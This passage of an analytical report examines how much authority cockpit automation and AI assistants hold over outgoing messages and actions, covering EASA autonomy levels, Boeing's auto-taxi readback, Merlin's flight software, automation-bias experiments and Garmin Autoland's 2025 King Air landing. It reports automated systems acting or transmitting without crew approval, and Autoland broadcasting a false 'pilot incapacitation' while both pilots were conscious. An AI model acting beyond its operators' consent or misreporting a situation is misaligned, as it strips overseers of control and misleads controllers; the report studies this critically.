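The five options don't map neatly onto this scale. The inform-only option belongs in Level 1. A message that the crew can veto looks like 2A if the veto counts as intervening in the action, but like 2B if sending it without approval counts as authority. Acting silently has no obvious place, because the pilots are in the cockpit but aren't told, whereas in 3A the system alerts the person and in 3B no person is involved.

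EASA's example of Level 1B is software that suggests radio frequencies. When a flight moves to another controller, the current controller reads out the new frequency. The software recognises the number and suggests it to the pilot, who checks it before anyone tunes the radio. The check takes almost no effort because the pilot has heard the same transmission. The suggestion could help when the audio is poor, though EASA warns of complacency and over-reliance.

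After the pilot accepts the frequency, the pilot may tune it by hand or the software may enter it into the radio. EASA puts both versions at 1B but says they need different levels of assessment. Its text is somewhat inconsistent, because it states that at 1B only the person carries out the chosen action, then adds in a note that Level 1 systems may act automatically and that this doesn't affect the level. A system that acts after the pilot consents can apparently be 1B, provided the pilot really makes the choice.

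The example of Level 2B is Proxima, a hypothetical AI co-pilot. EASA's scientific committee invented it because it had found no compelling Level 2 example outside research. Proxima would support a single pilot in a large airliner by handling navigation inputs, communication and failures. It would also monitor the pilot's workload and detect when the pilot can no longer fly the aircraft properly (incapacitation). In EASA's scenario, the autopilot fails on the descent from Paris to Frankfurt and the pilot has to fly by hand. Depending on what it detects, Proxima then interprets information, starts conversations, operates aircraft systems and talks to the controller.

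EASA says the pilot oversees Proxima's actions and can override them, but it doesn't specify which messages Proxima may send unprompted. It also expects the controller to know that the voice is an AI's and to tell the pilot if the AI seems to be malfunctioning. That gives the controller a new job, and the warning would go to a pilot who is already too busy to talk. The case needs more work in general; for example, its paragraph on Proxima's expected benefits is a copy of the one about the radio frequency suggestion.

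### The readback that needs no approval

Boeing's experimental auto-taxi system, which EASA classes as 2A, drives an airliner between gate and runway. Boeing and EASA are using it to try out future requirements for machine learning. EASA describes how a taxi would go:

1. Ground control gives a taxi clearance by ordinary radio.
2. The software picks out the flight's call sign, checks that the clearance is valid and interprets it.
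3. It reads the clearance back to ground control, and asks for clarification if necessary.
4. It plans a route and displays it. The crew confirms the route and activates the system.
5. The system steers, brakes and sets thrust, using a laser scanner to detect obstacles, while the crew monitors it and can take over at any time.

A readback repeats an instruction so that the controller can catch a mishearing. EASA notes that the crew can override the system at any point except the readback, because it goes out "automatically without a separate human approval". The pilots hear the readback and can correct it, but by then the controller has heard it too. On Sheridan's scale, the readback is at level 7 and the start of the movement is at level 5.

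EASA accepts that this transfers authority from the human to the machine and leaves the human with partial authority, which is how it describes Level 2B. It still classifies the system as Level 2A because the system has one predefined task and doesn't trade tasks with the crew as a 2B teammate would. EASA also reasons that a system should generally be assigned the level it most closely resembles, even if it has a few features of a higher one.

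The second reason contradicts EASA's rules. A system takes the highest level it meets, so one 2B function makes the whole system 2B. If the readback only raises doubt about the level, the applicant should assume the higher one.

EASA's best defence is another of its rules, under which applicants should classify a system by its high-level tasks and not split it into small functions. Here the task is taxiing, and reading back a clearance is a small part of it. But EASA says the rule is meant to avoid raising the level because of functions that the person isn't supposed to oversee, and in its scenario the crew does oversee the exchange with ground control, monitoring it and correcting it if necessary.

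The scale measures both how much the software may decide alone and how much it behaves like a teammate, which makes the auto-taxi system hard to classify. The system is 2B on the first measure, but only for the readback, and 2A on the second. EASA could reasonably classify the whole system as 2A if it also flagged the readback for separate scrutiny. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* puts the critical threshold in AI autonomy between 2A and 2B, because arrangements beyond it are unlike anything in today's cockpits, so the readback exception falls where classification matters most.

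The practical risk looks modest during taxiing because the aircraft is slow or stationary, a correction takes seconds, and the crew confirms the route before the aircraft moves. The risk is larger when ground control changes the clearance on the way. In EASA's scenario, the system then adjusts the route and reads back the change. The scenario doesn't mention a new confirmation, although a separate list of the system's duties includes asking for approval of the route before execution.

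A controller who hears a correct readback will also assume that the crew knows where it may go and where it must stop. When software produces the readback, a correct one shows only that the software interpreted the clearance correctly, because the controller would hear the same words even if neither pilot had been listening.

The auto-taxi argument is more worrying when applied to other systems. Imagine an assistant with nine functions that only advise the crew and a tenth that announces diversions to controllers. The argument would classify it as 1B, because it most closely resembles that level and one feature from a higher level shouldn't push it up. That can't be right for a function that may send rescue services to an airport the captain hasn't chosen. Classifying the system by the highest level it meets gives a much more sensible answer.

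Other systems handle taxi instructions without this problem. According to The Air Current, Airbus's DragonFly demonstrator, an A350-1000, transcribed the controller's instructions and overlaid them on a cockpit map of the airport. It therefore only informed the crew. Boeing's own trials at a NASA facility in California relied on consent. Boeing (2025) reports that engineers in a trailer transcribed controllers' instructions and sent them digitally to a Cessna Caravan, where the people on board accepted and confirmed them before taxiing by hand or switching on auto-taxi. Boeing describes no automatic readback. If accepting an instruction also sent the controller an acknowledgement, one press would approve both the message and the instruction.

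### Whether Issue 03 changes the answer

EASA published a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The proposal adds Level 3 applications, reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge (EASA, 2026). Some assistants without machine learning would therefore come into scope.

Neither that announcement nor the paper that EASA (2026) presented to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September reports a change to the auto-taxi classification. The closest evidence is a blog post about the draft's opening chapters, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), which describes Level 2 systems as able to choose and carry out actions automatically while the human keeps full control and can override them at any moment. Nobody can override a readback that the controller has already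 heard, so this wording would make the readback harder to fit into Level 2. These summaries don't settle whether the draft keeps the auto-taxi example or its reasoning, and the contradiction in Issue 02 remains unless EASA has removed it.

The September paper suggests a useful question for regulators to ask applicants: is the expected human role realistic in normal and abnormal operations? For the readback, this means asking whether a pilot monitoring the taxi would catch one wrong word before the controller moved on to the next aircraft.

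### What "Authorize" approves

Merlin, a company in Boston, is developing software that flies an aircraft and talks to controllers. CNN's *AI is learning to fly airplanes and aviation is starting to embrace it* (2026) describes a test flight over Rhode Island in a Cessna Caravan. The software processed instructions from a mock air traffic controller and answered over the radio in a computerised voice. Test pilot Matt Diamond said "Authorize", and the aircraft began turning to a new course.

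On the most natural reading, the word of approval authorised the turn. CNN mentions the radio reply before the approval and the turn immediately after it, and doesn't say whether Diamond could have stopped the reply. So the pilot consented to the manoeuvre, but there is no evidence that he consented to the message. If the events happened in that order, Merlin divides authority much as Boeing's auto-taxi system does, where the pilot's approval is needed for the movement but not for the message.

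According to AVweb's *Merlin Advances Autonomous Flight System Toward Certification*, Merlin's communication system interprets spoken instructions, generates responses, and can convert instructions about heading, altitude and airspeed into commands for the flight-control system. This design leaves room for the pilot to approve or block a command after the system has responded.

Merlin's *BAA Call 003 Final Report* (2023) covers earlier tests in which the language system already took voice commands from the crew through onboard microphones, as well as from controllers over the radio. The tests included 18 flights in Alaska, totalling more than 66 hours. A screen showed the crew the system's running interpretation of the radio traffic, which would let a pilot check it before approving anything.

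If the pilot approves only the turn and not the radio reply, the controller can be misinformed when the pilot refuses. Suppose the controller asks for a left turn to keep two aircraft apart, and the software replies that it is turning left. The pilot sees a thunderstorm there and says nothing, so the aircraft flies straight on while the controller believes it is turning. Controllers near airports often keep aircraft three nautical miles apart, and at 180 knots an aircraft covers that distance in one minute. The pilot must notice the mismatch and call to correct it, whereas a pilot who handled the radio would have said "unable". A test flight with a mock controller did not carry this risk because the controller was not separating real traffic.

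A single approval for both the reply and the turn would close the gap, but it would leave a short silence on the radio. Merlin could also have the software first acknowledge only receipt of the instruction, then promise compliance once the pilot has agreed.

New Zealand's aviation regulator has accepted Merlin's test evidence for the communication system and the flight control computer, according to AIN's *Merlin Clears a Certification Hurdle for AI in the Cockpit* (2026). The system is not yet certified, with one stage left before final compliance. Merlin's competitor Reliable Robotics keeps the autopilot engaged throughout the flight on its own Caravan, but an operator on the ground makes the radio calls and so approves every word.

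### The storm case under each option

In the sixth minute of the storm case, the assistant ranks airport A first while the captain leans towards B, which stays within reach until minute 10. The table assumes a one-minute veto window and a controller who clears the aircraft to A two minutes after receiving the message, both invented figures. It also assumes that nobody uses the veto and that the pilots notice each event as soon as they can.

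If the assistant waits for the crew and the pilots take until minute 10 to choose, the controller hears of the diversion four minutes later than from an assistant that acts alone, and has four minutes less to clear a path. The assistant in this example doesn't contact the airline, which hears only when a pilot or the controller tells it.

| Option | What the pilots know at minute 6 | What the controller hears, and when | When airport A hears | Time left to choose B once the pilots know that the controller expects A |
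|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inform only | A ranks first | The crew's choice, when a pilot calls | After that call, if the crew chooses A | Not applicable: the controller expects nothing yet, and the crew has all 4 minutes |
| Act after consent | A ranks first, and a message naming A awaits approval | The airport a pilot approves, on approval | After approval, if the crew approves A | Not applicable: the crew has all 4 minutes |
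| Act unless vetoed | A message naming A will go in one minute | "Diverting to A", at minute 7 | Soon after minute 7 | 3 minutes |
| Act and then report | A message naming A has just gone | "Diverting to A", at minute 6 | Soon after minute 6 | 4 minutes, less the time needed to call the controller |
| Act silently | A ranks first, but nothing about a message | "Diverting to A", at minute 6 | Soon after minute 6 | 2 minutes, starting when the controller clears them to A at minute 8 |

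## Why pilots miss what automation does and approve its mistakes

The storm table assumed that the pilots notice each event as soon as they can, but experiments with airline pilots since the early 1990s suggest that they often don't. Sometimes the crew doesn't know that the automation has acted, or a pilot approves a mistake when the automation requests approval. Requiring approval is supposed to keep the crew from missing what the automation does, so its value depends largely on how often pilots approve mistakes.

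### Modes and surprises

Autopilots and flight management systems have modes, which are settings that change how the system carries out the same instruction. Mode awareness means knowing which mode is active and what the system will do in it. Sarter and Woods (1993) studied mode awareness in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, a report for NASA. They collected pilots' experiences with the flight management system and ran an experiment on how well pilots understood it.

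*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001), a review written for the US Air Force, attributes the January 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg to a mode error. The crew meant to enter a descent angle of about three degrees, but the autopilot was in a mode that treated the number as a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute. At a typical approach speed, three degrees is roughly 800 feet per minute, so the aircraft descended about four times as fast as the crew intended and hit the ground several miles short of the runway.

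Olson calls this kind of event an automation surprise, in which the pilots fail to track or anticipate what the automation is doing and the aircraft does something they didn't intend. The information they need is often on a display. But according to Olson's summary of Sarter and Woods's later work on the A320, pilots of automated aircraft have largely stopped scanning all the instruments in turn. Instead, they check the indications that should change if the system is doing what they asked. They can therefore catch a system that fails to do what they asked, but they tend to miss anything else it does.

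For example, on some aircraft, changing the landing runway makes the flight management computer delete the altitude limits that the crew had programmed for the descent. The designers assumed that a new runway usually means landing from the opposite direction, which would make the old limits useless. But if the crew is only moving to a parallel runway, the controller still expects the aircraft to meet those limits. Pilots often don't check for the deletion, and the aircraft misses one of them.

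Some modes also change without any command from a pilot, and the indication on the display may be too subtle to notice. Even pilots who notice that something is wrong may not understand why. During an approach to Nagoya in April 1994, the copilot of an Airbus A300 accidentally engaged the mode for abandoning a landing. The autopilot trimmed the nose up to climb away while the pilots pushed it down to land, and they never worked out what was counteracting their inputs. The aircraft pitched up, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

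The Boeing 737 MAX is a severe case of automation acting without the crew's knowledge. Its MCAS software (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) moved the tail's horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down when a single sensor showed the nose too high relative to the airflow. MCAS needed no pilot approval, and Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manuals and training. On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, the sensor read about 21 degrees too high. According to Indonesia's final accident report (2019), the captain countered the nose-down movements more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The investigators listed the missing guidance on MCAS among the contributing factors. A day earlier, another crew had the same fault in the same aircraft and landed safely after switching off the electric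 trim. This disabled MCAS, though the crew did not know the software existed.

Boeing then told airlines about MCAS, but Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed four months later, killing 157 people. Ethiopia's preliminary report (2019) describes a crew that switched off the electric trim, could not move the stabiliser by hand and apparently switched the power back on, after which the nose went down again. Knowing that MCAS existed was not enough for pilots who had to diagnose the problem at low altitude with several warnings sounding. An unwanted message is far less dangerous than an unwanted dive, but developers of a cockpit assistant could easily repeat Boeing's earlier mistake by leaving an automatic message out of the training because they consider it minor.

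Messages are in one respect harder to catch than control movements. In all these accidents the aircraft behaved oddly, so the pilots could tell that something was wrong. When the assistant in the storm case tells the controller about airport A, nothing in the aircraft moves. Pilots who check only what they expect to change have no reason to open a list of sent messages.

Olson points out that people are less likely to detect an error when a long time passes between an instruction and its effect, and that on long flights a relief crew may be monitoring instructions that somebody else entered. Standing permission has both problems, because a captain could approve an automatic message at the gate and the pilots on duty when it goes out might not know about it.

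### Pilots want to be asked

*Automation management strategies*, a survey that Olson published with Nadine Sarter in 2000, asked 206 airline pilots about three ways to divide work with automation. Under management by consent, the automation cannot act until a pilot explicitly agrees. Under management by exception, it can start an action on its own, and the pilot steps in if necessary. The third arrangement was full automation. The pilots strongly preferred management by consent, and most often gave control as the reason. Of those surveyed, 78 percent reported that automation had surprised them at some point.

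The surveyed pilots' preference moved towards management by exception when time pressure or workload was high, and when the task was not critical. In a diversion, the crew is busy and short of time, which favours letting the software act without asking first, but telling a controller where the aircraft is going is among the most critical messages it could send, which favours asking. The survey's results fit better with a less critical message, such as one asking the airline to find a gate.

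Substantial numbers of pilots also said that overriding automation was too easy, too difficult, or both. Olson reports that in an earlier survey of pilots of highly automated aircraft, more than 75 percent of the reported override problems came from reprogramming the system, and the rest from taking manual control. Stopping a message is closer to reprogramming, because a pilot can't do it by pulling a control column.

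### Thirty pilots and eight faulty descents

In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) tested whether pilots could use the control they had asked for. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight descents while answering a series of clearances from air traffic control. Each descent contained a different conflict, which the pilots should have noticed and refused or corrected.

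*Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) defines the two main types of conflict. In a goal conflict, the clearance itself is wrong. In an implementation conflict, the clearance is fine but the automation carries it out badly. The right-hand column of this table gives invented equivalents for an outgoing message in the storm case.

| Conflict | What is wrong | Equivalent in an outgoing message |
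|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate goal | The clearance breaks another constraint or a regulation | "Diverting to C" at minute 6, when the aircraft would land there with 24 minutes of fuel instead of the required 30 |
| Impossible goal | The clearance doesn't fit the aircraft's current state, such as a descent to an altitude above it | A diversion by way of a point the aircraft has already passed |
| Automation does less than expected | Part of the task is left undone | The controller gets the message but the airline doesn't |
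| Automation does more than expected | The system takes an extra action | Approving a message to the airline also sends one to the controller |
| Automation does it differently | The system takes an unexpected route to the goal | A routine diversion goes out as a Mayday |

The pilots often failed to detect the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so let the automation go ahead. They missed implementation conflicts particularly often, most of all when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attribute this to poor feedback from the systems and the pilots' difficulty predicting what the systems would do.

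This is a problem for an approval button. A pilot can find a goal conflict by reading the message carefully, but an implementation conflict isn't in the message because it comes from what the software does after the pilot agrees. The datalink Mayday, with its automatic position reports, already works a little like this. A pilot who has forgotten about the reports approves more than the words on the screen.

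Olson's review describes flights from the same line of simulator work in which a system loaded datalink clearances directly into the autopilot and flight management computer, so pilots did not have to enter them. Pilots using this system were less likely to notice a clearance to "descend" to an altitude above them. When the aircraft began to climb, they were less aware of their current altitude, so they reacted late or started troubleshooting an autopilot that was working properly. Entering clearances by hand, though tedious, seems to have helped pilots check them.

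Nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened a page containing the information they needed still missed the error, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers. Pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours on the aircraft type were the least likely to detect bad behaviour by the automated datalink system. Olson suggests that they had forgotten some of their initial training and had not yet gained enough experience to make up for it.

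Trust also mattered. In his doctoral dissertation, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, Olson (1999) found that pilots with high trust in air traffic control tended to be worse at detecting conflicts, as did pilots with low trust in the automation. The first result makes sense, because a pilot who assumes that controllers don't make mistakes won't look for one. The second is odd, since suspicious pilots should be more careful. Perhaps they paid less attention to the displays that showed the conflict.

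In a similar case in September 2017, a fault in the unit that handles datalink messages stopped a controller's instruction to climb from reaching the crew of an Alaska Airlines aircraft. On the next flight, after somebody had reset the power, the unit delivered the old instruction without detecting that it was out of date. The crew accepted it and climbed 1,000 feet. In Aviation Week's *Countering Incorrect Flight Data in Flight, Part 3*, a writer who flies with datalink recalls being suspicious of its clearances when they were new and then accepting them "without a second thought".

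The datalink findings come from clearances sent to the cockpit. When pilots wrongly approve one, the mistake often shows up within seconds, as the aircraft climbs or turns the wrong way. The consequences of a mistaken outgoing message appear on the ground, where the pilots can't see them.

### A poor route through the thunderstorms

Both the clearances and the old climb instruction told pilots what to do. A diversion assistant recommends, and Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested what happens when a recommendation is bad. They gave 30 airline pilots four flights that needed a new route around bad weather. Each pilot used one of three versions of a planning tool:

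- Sketching: the pilot drew routes on a map, and the computer worked out fuel, time and altitudes.
- On request: the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them.
- Automatic: the computer also proposed a route as soon as it detected a problem, and the pilot could accept it or use the other tools.

The third flight, from Cheyenne to San Antonio, was designed to mislead. The computer treated the weather forecast as certain, so it automatically suggested an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms. Summer storms in Texas grow quickly, and these two could have merged. A route to the west was clearly better.

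| | Sketching | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second flight: chose the efficient northern route | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Third flight: chose the poor eastern route | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Third flight: worked out more than one kind of route in detail | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The bottom row is surprising. Pilots who received the automatic suggestion explored more than the others and still chose the bad route more often, so they weren't simply pressing "accept". Layton and colleagues describe how several of them noted the computer's eastern route, worked out a western one, and rejected it only because they saw moderate turbulence at some altitudes on its last third. With no other candidate in mind, they went back to the computer's route and examined it less strictly. One of these pilots said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route.

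The suggestion became the default, and an alternative had to be better to replace it. A captain asked to approve "Diverting to A" is in much the same position. Even a careful captain might find a fault with B and approve A, having checked A far less thoroughly.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a NASA report on this experiment by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, makes the strong claim that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. The counts were four pilots in one group of ten and one in the other. A standard exact test shows that if the designs made no difference, a gap at least that large in that direction would still appear about 15 percent of the time. The finding is credible because the pilots' spoken reasoning shows the suggestion steering them. A related paper, *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving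 Systems*, covers 27 dispatchers as well as 30 pilots and reaches the same conclusion. It finds that a recommendation presented early in a person's thinking affects both how they assess the situation and which option they choose.

The experiment also provides evidence in favour of computer advice, because pilots who planned their own routes sometimes chose poor ones. On the second flight, four of the ten pilots who had only the sketching tool chose a southern route that burned about 3 percent more fuel and took eight minutes longer, and three of the four did not look at the wind map. On the third flight, one of the ten planned a detour that burned 24 percent more fuel than the sensible western route, and another chose the poor eastern route without any computer advice.

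### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output or actions without checking them against other evidence. *Automation bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, studied this tendency in airline pilots during simulated flights and distinguished two kinds of error. Pilots make an omission error when they miss a problem because the automation failed to report it, and a commission error when they follow an automated instruction that other available information contradicts.

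Skitka measured both kinds of error with 80 students in *Automation*, a report for NASA. The students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed buttons when certain events occurred. Half had an automated aid that announced the events and told them what to press. Skitka warned these students that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges and map were always right. Across 100 events, the aid stayed silent on six and gave a wrong instruction on six more.

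| Events | Right answers with the aid | Right answers without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 on which it stayed silent | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which it gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students with the aid did better overall, gaining about 11 right answers where it was correct and losing about 6 where it was wrong. (The 6 is the total minus the other two figures.) If those rates held, the benefit would disappear once the aid got about a fifth of events wrong. The rates probably wouldn't hold exactly, because students would notice that the aid was often wrong and trust it less.

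Another comparison is more worrying for anyone relying on human approval. The aid would have scored 88 out of 100 if it had carried out its own instructions, and the students using it scored 88.7. They corrected between five and six of its twelve mistakes but missed five events it had announced correctly, so their checking improved the score by less than one event in a hundred.

On average, the students thought the aid was about 82 percent reliable, so they didn't trust it blindly. It actually gave notice of 94 percent of events. In the correlations, students who suspected it of more mistakes made fewer errors themselves, although Skitka's summary reports the opposite. Students who felt that the aid relieved them of responsibility made more errors.

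A second experiment tested 144 students, with half of the crews working alone and half in pairs. Adding a second person made no significant difference to errors, and neither did putting the word "Verify" next to every instruction. Telling students that they must verify each instruction didn't help much either. Only training that explained the two types of error and how people make them reduced commission errors, from an average of 3.8 out of six to 2.6. Omission errors did not fall.

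The participants were students doing a button-pressing task for course credit, and the second member of each pair was also solving multiplication problems. A first officer knows far more and has a stake in the landing. But Skitka reports that a parallel study with pilots also found automation bias in two-person crews. Olson cites research in which the second crew member caught relatively few errors because both pilots understood the situation in much the same way.

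### Newer AI advice, and whether explanations help

The Hamburg case in Zhang and colleagues' study is the closest modern counterpart to the Cheyenne flight. The computer did not account for the uncertainty in a forecast in the Cheyenne case, or for the other aircraft diverting to Hanover in the Hamburg case. In both, most of the pilots who accepted the advice knew enough to question it.

One possible remedy is to explain the recommendation to pilots. In Ternus's trials of IPAS, explanations made little difference to pilots' trust, but the trust pilots report may be a poor guide to what they do. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), a US Army study, starts from the observation that nobody knows how closely pilots' stated trust matches their actual use of automation.

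The 1994 experiment is a better test than it first appears, because the automatic version came with an explanation. The experimenters told each pilot that the computer had chosen its route to avoid all turbulence and precipitation. On the third flight that was true according to the forecast, and four of the ten pilots took the route. The explanation was accurate but left out the crucial point that the forecast might be wrong. Explanations built from the software's own criteria generally have this weakness. If an assistant explains its choice of A by fuel, wind and runway length, the pilot can check those three factors but gets no hint of any factor the assistant never considered.

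Explanations may help a pilot spot a wrong number, such as a fuel figure that leaves out the reserve. There is much less reason to think they help a pilot notice missing considerations, which are the bigger worry in a diversion.

### Is it still better to ask?

Supporters of consent can reasonably reply that a pilot who catches some mistakes is better than nobody catching any. No experiment described here shows that requiring approval makes outgoing messages worse than letting the software send them alone. Skitka's students resisted about 35 percent of the wrong instructions. If one message in ten were wrong and pilots caught only 35 percent of those, requiring approval would cut the wrong messages from 100 per thousand to 65.

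Those 35 corrected messages matter more than the student scores suggest, because the experiment counted every error the same. In flight, a correct message that waits 30 seconds for a busy pilot usually does little harm, while a wrong one may mobilize fire crews at the wrong airport. Asking for consent also shows the pilot the message at least once, so the controller's reply is less likely to come as a complete surprise.

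Olson describes a double bind in which an operator is responsible for a system without having the authority to control it. Letting software announce diversions on its own would put the captain in that position. Requiring the captain's consent formally restores that authority, but if the captain has no practical way of judging the message, it mostly shifts blame onto the captain. Olson expects pilots who can't assess a machine's proposal either to accept it blindly or to interfere when it is right.

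Olson notes that cockpit automation tends to reduce workload in cruise, when it is already low, and to raise it during departure and arrival, when it is already high. Approval requests also add work when pilots are busiest, because an assistant has the most messages to send when the most is going wrong. If it asks the crew to approve five messages in the storm case, and each takes 15 seconds to read and answer, that uses 75 seconds, nearly a third of the four minutes they have left to choose B.

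Rushing checks saves time but removes most of their benefit. Under time pressure, people use less information and tend to lock onto one strategy, and the pilots in Olson and Sarter's study missed more conflicts. In 1995, the crew of a Boeing 757 approaching Cali, Colombia, was rushing after accepting an unexpected straight-in approach. To fly to a beacon called Rozo, they entered "R". The flight management computer followed this entry and turned the aircraft towards a different beacon near Bogotá, around 100 miles away in the opposite direction. The pilots took almost a minute to realise that the aircraft had turned, and it hit a mountain.

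Approval becomes a formality well before pilots stop reading the messages. It is close to a formality when the assistant is nearly always right, because refusing then feels like a mistake, or when checking a message means searching other pages. It is also a formality when the button does more than its label suggests, however attentive the pilot is. In any of these situations, a crew can press "approve" in good faith, and the record of their consent will look exactly like the record of a considered decision.

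The timing of the request matters too. In the sixth minute of the storm case, the captain has thought about the choice and is leaning towards B, so they would probably refuse a request to approve "Diverting to A". If the assistant had asked in the first minute, before the captain had compared the airports, A would have been the default, and the captain would have needed a reason to choose B.

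## The King Air that reported its pilots incapacitated

Garmin, an American avionics manufacturer, built its emergency Autoland for situations in which the pilot is unconscious and cannot approve the system's actions. Autoland chooses an airport, flies there, lands and announces its plans by radio, all without anyone's approval. American and European regulators approved it in 2020, and by October 2026 more than 2,500 aircraft had it, according to *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* (Walsh, 2026).

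Autoland has had one recorded emergency use. On 20 December 2025, it landed a King Air, a twin-engine turboprop, at an airport near Denver and broadcast "pilot incapacitation" on the way. Both pilots were conscious, and one was explaining on a different frequency that the cabin had lost pressure.

### What starts it

Anyone on board can start Autoland by pressing a button, which in the King Air is red and sits on the centre pedestal under a clear guard. The system can also start by itself after a long period without input or a loss of cabin pressure (King Air Magazine, 2023, gives the King Air's timings), or after erratic flying (FAA, *Emergency Autoland Overview*).

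- Inactivity: if nobody uses a Garmin control for 20 minutes, a message appears on the display. After another minute it turns amber and a chime sounds. Thirty seconds later it turns red and Autoland begins.
- Loss of cabin pressure: above 20,000 feet, if the cabin air becomes as thin as it is at 12,500 feet, the autopilot turns the aircraft 90 degrees left and descends to 15,000 feet. Garmin calls this emergency descent mode. If the crew does nothing for one minute after the aircraft levels off, Autoland begins.
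- Erratic flying: the autopilot steadies the aircraft and checks whether the pilot responds. If not, Autoland begins.

Each of these is a period in which the pilot can cancel, and its length varies with the aircraft. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024), a safety notice for controllers and pilots, puts the time for cancelling at up to 10 seconds after a button press and two minutes after automatic activation.

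In an ordinary veto window, silence only lets the action go ahead, but here the system also treats it as evidence that the pilot is incapacitated. Franklin (2021) writes in *Emergency Autoland*, an explainer for EASA, that the system monitors the pilot's activity, the aircraft's attitude and the cabin pressure. None of these measures the pilot's health, so the system cannot distinguish an unconscious crew from one that has decided to leave the controls alone.

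### From activation to engine shutdown

Autoland searches for an airport within 200 nautical miles, or within the aircraft's remaining endurance if that is less. Its choice depends on runway length, weather, wind, terrain and fuel, and the airport must have a published satellite-guided approach. It is more likely to pick an airport with a control tower, but unlikely to pick one that handles more than 15 million passengers a year. Autoland flies to the airport it rates best, whereas prototypes such as EIAAA rank airports for a crew to choose from.

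For the first 25 seconds the aircraft normally flies straight and level, which gives controllers time to move conflicting traffic. Then it turns towards the airport. Autoland lowers the flaps and landing gear, flies the approach, cuts the power 45 feet above the runway and brakes to a stop on the centreline. In the King Air, it shuts down the engines when the aircraft slows below five knots. The aircraft stays on the runway and blocks other traffic from using it.

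Autoland does not follow controllers' instructions and cannot detect other aircraft. It may land against the direction of other traffic, and it will not abandon the landing if something is blocking the runway. The best argument for letting it transmit without permission is that everyone else has to get out of its way, and they can only do that if they know where it is going.

### Five set messages

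When activated, the system switches the transponder to the emergency code, 7700, and notifies its manufacturer, Garmin, by satellite. A synthetic voice then broadcasts messages from a fixed set, which the Civil Aviation Authority's notice lists in full.

| When | Frequency | Content |
|---|---|---|
| On activation | The pilot's last active frequency | "Mayday" three times, the tail number, news that an emergency automatic landing system is active, and a request to stand by |
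| Once there is a destination, and repeatedly near the airport | The last active frequency, later the airport's own | Tail number, "pilot incapacitation", position, minutes to landing, runway and airport |
| Once there is a destination, and if the runway changes | 121.5 MHz, the emergency frequency | Tail number, diverting to the airport and runway |
| If there is no destination yet | The last active frequency, then 121.5 MHz | Tail number, "pilot incapacitation", searching for a destination |
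| After landing | The airport's frequency and 121.5 MHz | Aircraft disabled on the runway |

The system fills in the tail number, position, time, runway and airport in these messages, all of which it can look up or calculate. "Pilot incapacitation" is part of the fixed wording, so the system sends it whether a passenger has pressed the button beside a collapsed pilot or the cabin has lost pressure and both pilots are wearing masks.

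### Cancelling it, and using the radio

A pilot can deactivate Autoland at any time with one press of either the "AP" key on the autopilot controller or the disconnect button on the yoke, according to Garmin's (2023) announcement of the system for the King Air 200. The display then confirms that Autoland is off and shows passengers how to restart it in case someone deactivated it by accident.

According to the same announcement, passengers can talk to air traffic control by following instructions on a display, but it doesn't give the frequency. The Civil Aviation Authority says that anyone who presses the push-to-talk switch transmits on 121.5 MHz. Pressing the switch also cuts off any automatic message in progress and delays the next one until at least 30 seconds after the switch is released. The fixed frequency is sensible for a frightened passenger, who doesn't have to tune the radio.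 But a pilot who was talking to a controller a minute earlier loses that controller's frequency, and can get it back only by also cancelling the automatic landing.

### The flight on 20 December

The aircraft, a 1984 King Air B200 registered N479BR, was flying from Aspen with two pilots and no passengers. A workshop had installed Autoland in it that February. Most of the times below come from *King Air autolands in Colorado* by AOPA, the American pilots' association, which used tracking data and tower recordings. The rest of the sequence comes from AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* and the operator's statement.

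| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:43 p.m. | N479BR leaves Aspen |
| Before 2:00 | Climbing through 23,000 feet, it loses cabin pressure and both pilots put on oxygen masks. It turns north-east and descends to 18,000 feet |
| About 2:00 | Flight-tracking hobbyists notice code 7700 |
| 2:05 | The tower at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport starts keeping other aircraft away. The King Air is about 25 nautical miles off |
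| Under a minute later | The controller describes it as "nordo", meaning an aircraft without radio |
| About 2:10 | The synthetic voice comes up on the tower frequency, reporting "pilot incapacitation" and a landing in 19 minutes |
| Shortly before landing | The controller tells another pilot that the airport is closed, and clears the King Air to land on any runway, "if you can hear me" |
| About 2:19 | The King Air lands and stops on the runway |

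Fire service video shows two people with backpacks leaving the aircraft while its propellers were still turning slowly. Neither needed treatment. Controllers told other pilots to expect the airport to be closed for at least 30 to 60 minutes. The King Air flew to Oklahoma City the next day at 11,000 feet.

The estimate of 19 minutes looks wrong too. If AOPA's times are right, the aircraft landed about nine minutes after that broadcast. The error was harmless, since the tower had already cleared the area.

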